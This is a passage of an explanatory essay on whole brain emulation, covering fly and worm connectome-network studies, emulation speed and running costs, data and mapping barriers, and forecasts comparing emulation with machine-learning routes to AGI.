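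*Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used the wiring of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons, and kept the connections fixed. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a controller with an adult fly's wiring to move a virtual fly's body. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) trained a network with a male fly's wiring on two tasks that no fly faces: adding whole numbers with a sum of up to 100, and matching descriptions to events on the fly's legs, such as strong pressure on one leg before weak movement on another.

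| Study | Task | Real wiring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Recognising handwritten digits | 98% correct | Lower for simple layered networks of the same size |
| Yu and colleagues | Sorting small photographs into ten categories | 58% correct | Lower for simple layered networks of the same size |
| Jin and colleagues | Steering through a fast turn (average error, lower is better) | 8.3° | 13.6° for rewired connectome, 13.9° for a layered network |
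| Cho and colleagues | Adding pairs of numbers not used in training | 92.8% correct | 67.9% for rewired connectomes |
| Cho and colleagues | Matching descriptions to the order of two events | 61.6% correct | 44.2% for rewired connectomes (16.7% by chance) |

To rewire a connectome, a program repeatedly picks two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and changes them to run from A to D and from C to B. Every neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but has different partners. The fly's own arrangement of connections therefore seems to have helped with both of Cho and colleagues' tasks. The best of 20 further rewired versions of the language network scored 58.9%, against 71.4% for the real wiring under the same conditions.

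That doesn't mean the fly's brain contains anything like arithmetic. The connectome specified only which neurons connect, and training set the strengths of all 25.6 million connections, starting from random values. The advantage might also come from two-way links, which are a quite general feature. About 30% of the connections in the real network had a partner running the opposite way, compared with about 0.5% after rewiring. Cho and colleagues suggest testing controls that keep these links.

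Another comparison shows how the choice of control can mislead. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared a model of the fly's visual system with a randomly connected version. After five training steps, the average error was 0.51 with the real wiring and 0.70 with the random wiring. But both networks had started from values that an earlier team found by training the real wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random values, the gap disappeared. Dhiman trained the networks for at most ten steps, so the result applies to early learning and doesn't show how well either network could eventually do.

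Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, found a similar problem in a model that learns more like an animal. It represents the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that links smells to rewards and punishments. It learns when dopamine signals weaken its synapses. The modeller has to choose values such as how excitable each type of cell is. When Liu tuned these values freely for each network, the network with the real output wiring remembered smells better than one with shuffled wiring, by 9 percentage points. When he allowed only values consistent with recordings from flies, it did 9 points worse. With the mix of active cells that the recordings suggest, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Liu attributes this to a fault in the model rather than in the fly.

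One feature of the wiring, the separation between dopamine signals for reward and punishment, did help under every method of comparison. This is better evidence about natural intelligence than the addition scores, because the separation helps with something flies learn to do.

Results for other animals are also mixed. In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) used the worm's 297-neuron wiring as a fixed network and trained only its output. Altered versions that performed better tended to be more sensitive to the network's settings, while the worm's own wiring was comparatively stable. *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2024) reports that networks based on human wiring did worse than random ones in some earlier studies and better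 in others.

### A year in less than four days

An emulation could also run faster than the brain it copies, given enough computing power. At 100 times real time, it would live through a year in 3.65 days and a 40-year career in about five months. A virtual body and surroundings would have to run at the same speed. A person who took a minute to answer a question would seem to the emulation to take an hour and 40 minutes.

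The gain is smaller for work that involves waiting. If thinking makes up a fraction *f* of a project and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

For a project that would take a person a year, with *s* = 100, this gives:

| Share of the year spent thinking | Time the emulation needs | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
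| 50% | 184 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 40 days | 9 times |
| 99% | 7 days | 50 times |
| 100% | 3.65 days | 100 times |

A mathematician might come close to the last row. A biologist who has to wait for cells to grow would be nearer the first.

Mandelbaum reports that some writers call a human-level mind running at much greater speed "weak superintelligence". Chalmers doesn't count greater speed alone as greater intelligence. The distinction matters less when there is a deadline. In a three-hour exam, an emulation running 100 times faster than the original person would have twelve and a half days to think, and would probably score higher. But the person could have had all the same ideas, given the same time and books.

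Chalmers points out that making an emulation more accurate doesn't keep making it more intelligent, since at best it matches the original. To get beyond human ability, someone would have to change the emulated brain, or use what they learned from it about thinking to build something else.

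## Brain emulation as a route to AGI, compared with machine learning

An emulated human brain might be able to do a person's work, but emulation will affect how AGI arrives only if someone builds one before machine learning produces AGI, or soon enough afterwards to be useful. Ten years ago, expecting emulation to come first was a respectable view. Since then, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain measurement, and most forecasts now place AGI before human brain emulation.

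### What people used to expect

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom treated emulation largely as an engineering problem, since a team could copy a brain without knowing how it thinks. Other routes to human-level AI seemed to need theoretical breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom accepted that emulation would probably succeed eventually, but he thought AI would reach human level first. He argued that researchers who had copied parts of a brain could use what they learned to build a brain-like AI before anyone finished a whole emulation.

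The economist Robin Hanson expected emulations, which he called "ems", to come first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he drew on conversations with experienced AI researchers, whom he had asked how far their own specialities had progressed towards human ability in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At a steady pace, reaching human ability would therefore take two to four centuries in total. Hanson thought ems would arrive within about a century, and he described an economy run by cheap copies of a few very productive people.

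His forecast for AI now looks poor. In 2022, the fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ operations per second, the roadmap's estimate of the computing power needed for a spiking model of a human brain, but researchers still lack the measurements to put into such a model.

### Too little data

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better emulations is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. For example, Schons (2026) reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI) at 1/120 of a real brain's speed. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth as many synapses as a real one has.

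Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm and about 80% of the brain of a zebrafish larva, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. Figures from Schons, who led the project behind their report, show how far mammals are from a complete recording. The best optical methods sample a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements per second. Sampling a mouse's 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements per second, 700 times as many. A human brain sampled at the same rate would take 17.2 trillion, or 860,000 times as many.

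Zanichelli and colleagues say that the amount of data researchers can acquire has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would take about 40 years to be able to record a whole mouse brain and about 85 to record a human one. Even with tenfold growth per decade, it would take nearly 30 and 60 years. The trend may not continue that long, because light scatters in deep tissue.

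Emulating a mammal any earlier would therefore require modellers to work out what neurons do from their structure and molecules, which can be measured in a dead brain. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The worm experiments showed that a wiring diagram alone isn't enough for it, so the scans would have to capture much more.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide are dedicated to pursuing brain emulation directly.

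### Why the price of a mouse connectome fell

Mapping has improved faster than recording. Schons compares his estimate for a mouse connectome with a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity.

| | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Schons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years | Light microscopes and swollen tissue |
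| Proofreading | $7–21 billion, by people | Mostly automatic |
| Total cost | About $7–21 billion | About $100 million |
| Total time | Up to 17 years | About five years |

Nearly all of the 2023 cost was for proofreading. Software traces each neuron through millions of images, but it sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons together. A person then has to find and fix the mistakes, which can take 40 hours or more for a single mouse neuron. Schons attributes the lower estimate to three methods:

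- **Expansion microscopy.** A gel like the absorbent material in nappies swells the tissue to about twenty times its width. A light microscope can't separate points closer than about 200 nanometres, but points 10 nanometres apart in the original tissue are 200 apart after swelling. Light microscopes are cheaper than electron microscopes, and dyes can also show which proteins are present.
- **Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which coloured antibodies then reveal. The tracing software can follow a colour instead of guessing which grey outline continues into the next image.
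- **Automatic checking.** Google's PATHFINDER learned from thousands of verified neurons what real ones look like. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores whether the result is a plausible neuron. Schons says that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

The $100 million figure is probably too low for the first map. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 80 still leaves $90–260 million before any imaging costs, so the barcodes would have to remove most of the remaining work. Later in the same essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions. That would still be a very large drop in cost, but nobody has yet used these methods on a whole mouse brain.

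### Costs and dates for emulations

Emulating a brain requires more than a connectome. The table gives Schons's estimates for the first convincing emulations. For the mouse and human estimates, Schons assumes that researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's.

| Animal | Wiring mapped so far | Cost of first emulation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or zebrafish larva | Whole adult fly; zebrafish map in progress | About $100 million | Within three to eight years |
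| Mouse | About 1 mm³ of a brain of 420–460 mm³ | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | About 1 mm³ of a brain of more than a million mm³ | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

Schons calls the mouse and human figures optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, he says, and a mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer. A human emulation could therefore arrive anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He also assumes in his cost estimate for a human emulation that prices will keep falling. At today's equipment prices, he estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion.

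The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) repeats the three-to-eight-year range for the fly and zebrafish and puts human emulation probably a few decades away. This isn't independent confirmation, since one of the institute's researchers co-authored the report that Schons led. Another co-author, Philip Shiu, owns shares in Eon Systems. People who work on emulation know the obstacles best, but they also have reasons to be hopeful.

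An emulation built by these dates might still not be AGI. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would be generic brains that still needed an education.

### Machine learning by late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set of problems, according to QbitAI's *The last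 high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

These systems still cannot do the full range of human mental work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the results in both case studies.

Forecasters disagree about how quickly the remaining gap will close. At the fast end, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's measure doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, it would rise from 16 hours in spring 2026 to a full working month by about mid-2027. At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, under which a system must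 outperform leading professionals in almost every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus forecasts fall between the two.

*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Anders Sandberg's median date for whole brain emulation is 2064, and that researchers tend to expect the first AGI to come by another route.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
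| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
| Schons, optimistic case | Human brain emulation | Late 2040s |
| Sandberg, in *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* | Technology for whole brain emulation | 2064 (median) |

Emulation could therefore come first only if machine learning progressed as slowly as the institute's panel expects and emulation went about as well as Schons hopes. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

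### What an emulation would cost to run

The fullest comparison of the two routes is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by a LessWrong user called djbinder. It concludes that emulations will come too late and cost too much to matter during the arrival of AGI. The cost estimate works like this:

1. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. Storing the strength, targets and learning state of each one takes about 32 bytes, or roughly 5 million gigabytes in total.
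2. Storing some of the numbers less precisely reduces this to about 3.5 million gigabytes.
3. Leaving out the weakest synapses might reduce it to about 2 million, though nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after such pruning.
4. An H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. The emulation therefore needs some 20,000 chips.
5. At $2 per chip per hour, it costs about $40,000 an hour.

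According to the memo, this hardware also can't reach the hundredfold speeds that make emulation sound so powerful. The program has to update its neurons every 100 microseconds of brain time. At human speed, the chips have all 100 microseconds for each update, and the arithmetic for the neurons takes about 11. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds, which leaves some time to exchange spikes. At ten times, they have only 10, which isn't enough even for the arithmetic.

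An hour of the emulated person's work would cost about $40,000 at human speed or $8,000 at five times human speed, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. A language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while the emulation would need several hours at those rates. Raising a generic newborn brain to age 20 would take four years at the faster speed and cost about $1.4 billion in chip rental.

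These figures come largely from appendices that an AI model wrote, and they are based on chips designed for other purposes. Neuromorphic hardware might be cheaper. A less detailed model might be too, since djbinder cites an estimate that matching the brain's abilities takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, hundreds of times fewer than the emulation uses. Distillation, which means training a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation, could produce such a model. If that cut the cost a thousandfold, an emulated professional would be cheaper than a living one.

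But unless the smaller network also kept the brain's internal dynamics, it would be a machine learning system trained to imitate a brain, not an emulation. It would still have to compete with systems engineers had designed for the work from the start, and djbinder thinks it would lose. This is likely for most tasks, because the human brain evolved under limits on energy, size and materials that a data centre doesn't have. It is less certain for work where people want a particular person's judgement.

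### AI that helps to build emulations

Machine learning could also make emulation possible much sooner. PATHFINDER already does some of the work that made connectomes too expensive. But Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up that work, because chemistry limits how fast tissue can soak, swell and take up dye, and a delay at any one of dozens of steps holds up the rest.

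The memo asks how long a human emulation would take if AGI already existed and money were no obstacle.

| Step | Time needed | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature |
| Scan and emulate at least one mouse, then check its behaviour | 2–4 months | Each attempt takes weeks, and the first may fail |
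| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps have to happen largely in order, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total. The memo's overall estimate is about six months at the very best and more realistically over a year. If AGI arrived in the early 2030s, a human emulation might then follow in the same decade, well before Sandberg's median date. Emulation would then be a result of machine learning rather than a route to AGI.

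The first step is the hardest to estimate. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a proposed crash programme, includes an argument that an emulation can ignore most of the chemistry inside a cell. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, which leaves chemicals too little time to spread much further than the tiny gap at a synapse. If this is right, the model can leave out gene regulation and microtubules, and the main obstacle would be labelling the proteins in each neuron's membrane.

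The argument works for fast actions, such as a quick reply or catching a ball, but not for learning, which involves changes over hours and days that slow chemistry can affect. The memo notes that sedatives can impair memory formation, and that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. If the learning rules were slightly wrong, an emulated person might seem normal at first and then gradually change, like someone on a long course of the wrong drug.

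A scan of a dead brain doesn't reveal these rules, and nobody knows how many laboratory measurements it would take to get them right. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion.

### Brain maps as a source of designs for AI

Research on emulation might speed up AI without ever producing an emulation, as Bostrom suggested in 2014. The Allen Institute counts this as a benefit, since brains learn efficiently and use little energy. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* treats it as a danger. The post argues that the hoped-for benefits come only with complete success, and that getting some of a brain's abilities into a computer is much easier than getting all of them. It concludes that a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem will mostly have helped people build dangerous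 AI.

The memo estimates that this effect would be tiny. Neuroscience contributed directly to the idea of artificial neural networks and to networks that recognise images, but the later advances the memo lists, including the transformer design behind today's language models, drew little or nothing from the study of brains. The memo therefore attributes about 3% of AI progress to neuroscience. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.21%, so the investment would bring AGI forward by less than a day for each year that AGI was away.

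That calculation treats progress as smooth, but the post's concern is a single discovery, such as how the cortex learns so much from so few examples. The memo also includes a version that assumes a 20% chance per decade of a discovery worth five years of progress, which raises the 3% figure to 10% and the effect to about two and a half days. The effect is small mainly because $100 million is a small share of neuroscience funding, and it would not be small for a project large enough to emulate a human brain.

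In the LessWrong discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, one commenter accepts the argument about full emulation projects but defends mapping connectomes. The commenter thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, so small studies can already reveal it and a whole-brain map would add little. The map would help more with the older parts of the brain that produce drives such as loneliness and compassion. These parts contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers characterise only about ten a year, so characterising them all would take centuries. The commenter hopes that understanding these drives would help engineers build AI that cares about people.

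The post's author replies that the argument was never mainly about connectomes alone. The remaining disagreement is over how much risk of faster AI progress is acceptable in exchange for safety research. The mapping project looks like the better choice of the two because its benefits don't depend on finishing an emulation.

### If AI development slowed down

Some people hope that emulations could make the arrival of AGI safer. Many copies of a trusted person could supervise AI systems, or an emulation with human values could be gradually improved into a superintelligence. If the memo's dates are right, either plan would require governments or companies to hold back other AI until emulations were ready.

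Suppose that such a moratorium has the same probability *h* of collapsing each month, and that emulations take *T* months to build. Earlier research that saves a small number of months, Δ, makes a difference only if the moratorium lasts almost until emulations would have been ready but collapses just before. The probability of that is roughly

Δ × *h* × e^(−*hT*)

The memo estimates that a $100 million investment made now would save about 0.3 months. With *T* = 12 months, the formula gives:

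| Average length of the moratorium | Chance that saving 0.3 months makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 0.4% |

A short moratorium would collapse before emulations were ready, with or without the extra research, and a long one would leave enough time without it. djbinder therefore puts the chance that the research makes the difference at 0.3%. The memo also estimates a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, a 10% chance that the world could agree on a moratorium in that case, and a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe if both are true. Multiplying these four figures gives a risk reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for the $100 million.

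The two 10% figures are guesses, and raising each to 50% would make the result 25 times larger. The money saves only 0.3 months because of the assumption that AGI would quickly redo most of today's research. Someone who expects AGI to come late, or to be less helpful in a laboratory, should put a higher value on starting now. But the requirement for a pause of a year or more is hard to avoid. Leading AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, but according to Axios, the pause OpenAI announced that August in some of its training lasted two weeks.

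The memo's other objection, which is less convincing, is that an emulated person might be no more trustworthy than an AI system, since researchers can examine and test AI models much more thoroughly than people. An emulation is also a program, so its operators could record every simulated neuron and rerun the same situation as often as they liked. They might not understand what they saw, but that is also a problem with large AI models. A better objection is that a person who had been scanned, copied and altered would be in circumstances nobody has experienced, so their past good character would be a weak guide to how they would act.

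The philosopher Bradford Saad once thought emulations might help make AI safe, but he has become pessimistic because of similar concerns about timing. He says he would want to reconsider if AI progress stalled for a long time.

### What the answer about consciousness would change

Most of these forecasts don't depend on whether an emulation would have experiences. It would require the same scans, chips and learning rules either way, and face the same competition from AI. The table shows where each view about experience makes a difference.

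| View | Effect on when an emulation could do a person's work | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | None directly, though concern for the emulation could slow the work | Failed tests, copying and deletion could harm someone |
| Biological naturalism | None, unless living cells process information in ways that no program can match | The emulation can't be harmed, but no one survives in it either |
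| IIT | None | A move to neuromorphic hardware, perhaps to save money, could create a conscious system |
| Electromagnetic fields (McFadden) | Some delay, because the program must also calculate the fields | Hardware with the right physical fields could be conscious |
| Non-computable physics (Penrose) | It never could, for work that requires understanding | Machine learning on ordinary computers would fail at the same work |

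Penrose's view that no algorithm can reproduce human understanding is the only one that would completely change the forecasts. It would change them for both brain emulation and machine learning, because an emulated brain and a trained AI model are both algorithms.

For functionalists, the main effect is moral. The steps that make emulation practical, such as testing faulty versions and running a copy for years to train a network that needs less computing power, would be unethical to do to a person without consent. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict sharply for emulations, because a cautious developer would want to alter the emulated mind and watch it constantly. Saad is particularly doubtful that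 anyone would develop emulations in a morally acceptable way. If regulators took these concerns seriously, emulation would fall further behind machine learning, even if the technical work were on schedule.

Whether people expect emulations to be conscious could also affect who funds the research. Current scanning methods destroy the brain, so people hoping to survive as emulations have a reason to fund it only if they expect the copy to be conscious and to be them. A company that only wants tasks done has no such reason to prefer an emulation to a cheaper AI system.

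Whether ems have experiences matters most for judging a world like the one Hanson described. The main post in an Econlib (2016) exchange about his book calls one possible outcome the worst thing that would ever have happened, and says that not even an infinite population of ems would make up for it. A reader, Peter Gerdes, replies that replacing brain cells with chips seems no worse than replacing arms and legs with better artificial ones, as long as ems have experiences. If they don't, no one in a world of only ems would benefit from their work.
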